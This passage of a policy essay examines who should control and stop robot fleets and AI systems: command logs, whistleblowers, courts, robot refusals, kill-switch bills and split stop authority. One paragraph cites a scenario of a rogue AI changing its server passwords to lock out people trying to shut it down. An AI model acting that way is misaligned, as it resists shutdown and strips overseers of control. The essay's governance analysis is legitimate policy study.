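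Publishing each command immediately could reveal a police operation or help an attacker. The maker could instead publish a fingerprint of each command at once, as in a public log of updates, and the full command some months later. A dishonest maker might omit commands, or split one large command into hundreds of small ones to stay below a reporting threshold. An inspector could catch this by comparing the published record with the logs in a sample of machines. A government could defeat the system more easily by ordering the maker to keep a command secret.

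### Who can object?

Employees are often outsiders' only source of information about a secret command. American law prohibits retaliation against car industry workers who report safety defects or violations, and NHTSA can pay them 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported faulty engines.

This whistleblower protection constrains managers, but it does not cover workers at a company that makes only humanoids. An order to stop serving a district might not break any safety law, so an engineer who reported it might not be protected. Employees also can't report an order they don't know about, and fewer of them will know if software prepares and sends the commands.

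**Courts** can overrule both companies and governments, but they are slow. SpaceX has made it harder for its shareholders to go to court. According to National Law Review, they must take federal securities claims to arbitration, and at the share price when SpaceX went public, they would have needed more than $53 billion of stock to sue directors on the company's behalf. Customers and regulators can still sue. Judges often defer to the government in national security cases. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions in 2026 about closely related Pentagon actions against Anthropic. Court review would be more useful if a broad stop order lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it, because a delay in court would then end the order.

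Machines could also refuse some orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and Torges includes refusals on legal grounds among his safeguards. AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests, but fleets of robots have refused requests only in simulation.

A robot that refused unlawful orders would constrain its maker, its owner and the government more directly than any other safeguard here. But it would be easy to deceive. A car told to park on a bridge can't tell that 200 others have received the same order, and each order might be lawful on its own. The maker could also delete the rule with an update, and an intruder might persuade the robot to ignore it. Refusal would work best for a few plain cases, such as an order to drive at a person, where the robot needs little context to recognise the harm. A robot with broad discretion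 over its orders might refuse to clear the way for an ambulance.

### Who may pull a kill switch?

American lawmakers began debating a similar question about AI models in the summer of 2026. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. Certain powerful systems would have to support throttling, suspension and complete shutdown, according to TechTarget. A revenue threshold of $500 million would probably limit the bill to large companies.

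The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the opposite view. It begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that runs through those servers might not work, just as an order to a robotaxi company fails if the company can't reach its cars. A switch also gives an intruder something valuable to steal.

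Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the objection that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. That objection is weaker for robots, because a British official who can't switch off a data centre in Texas can still have police remove a robotaxi from a street in Leeds.

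Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who may trigger one, what it shuts off and when that is justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports that experts are still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. Klaassen and Frazier wrote about AI models, but the same questions can be used to check which existing powers over networks and fleets have clear limits.

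| Stop | Who triggers it | What it stops | Ground for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California geofencing directive | Emergency officials | Driverless cars in one area | A sudden threat to life, health, property or essential services |
| Waymo freeway order | California's DMV | Waymo's driverless cars on freeways | Imminent hazard, with a right to a hearing |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' use of two models, and in practice everyone's | National security, with no published threshold |
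| Reported Starlink order, 2022 | SpaceX's chief executive | Service in Kherson and nearby areas | None published |

California's two powers do fairly well on all three questions. They cover a defined activity, and officials must make findings specified by law before they act. It was clear who sent the order to Anthropic, but the grounds for it were poorly defined, and it stopped far more than it named. The reported Starlink order was not based on any public rule, so nobody outside SpaceX could have said whether Musk was exceeding his authority.

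### The case for leaving one party in charge

The most obvious advantage of concentrated authority is speed. Tesla and Waymo each responded to the camera and floodwater faults on the day they appeared, without assembling a committee. If an intruder were steering a fleet, people could die during a ten-minute delay spent waiting for key holders to approve a response.

A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, the maker and the software supplier can't simply blame each other. If five bodies had approved a harmful update, each could say it had relied on the other four.

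Founders also argue that strong voting control protects a company from a hostile takeover. An investor who bought a robot maker for its cash, or on behalf of a foreign state, would also gain control of its fleet. Musk makes a version of this argument when he worries that shareholders might remove him on bad advice. This is a reasonable argument for protection against a sudden takeover, but a sunset clause or a narrow golden share could provide that protection without making one person irremovable for life.

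The arguments from speed and responsibility mostly support giving one party the power to command a fleet, but another party can hold the power to stop it. American rocket launches worked this way for decades. The launch operator flew the rocket, and a safety officer at the range could destroy it if it strayed towards people but could not steer it. This division did not slow launches or leave any doubt about who was responsible for what. SpaceX began using an automatic destruct system on its Falcon 9 in 2017.

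A fleet's maker could keep sole responsibility for driving and repairs, while a public safety body could hold back an update or withdraw cars from an area. That body would have no power to write software or to direct cars except to clear an area. An official who misused these powers could interrupt service but could not use the cars for a new purpose.

The rocket analogy is limited because a rocket usually fails over empty ocean, while a fleet-wide stop can strand passengers and block ambulances. Giving more bodies the power to stop the fleet also raises the chance of a wrongful stop. Suppose five bodies could each stop the fleet alone, and each independently had a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year. The chance of at least one wrongful stop would be about 9.6%. If any two had to agree, it would fall to about 0.4%.

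One official could have the power to clear a few streets for an hour, but a halt across a city would need a second body's agreement and would expire unless a court extended it. The maker would have to follow the same rules when it stopped machines for any reason other than a fault. A stop can do damage even if nobody takes control of the machines, as happened when Musk reportedly ordered Starlink service cut over Kherson.
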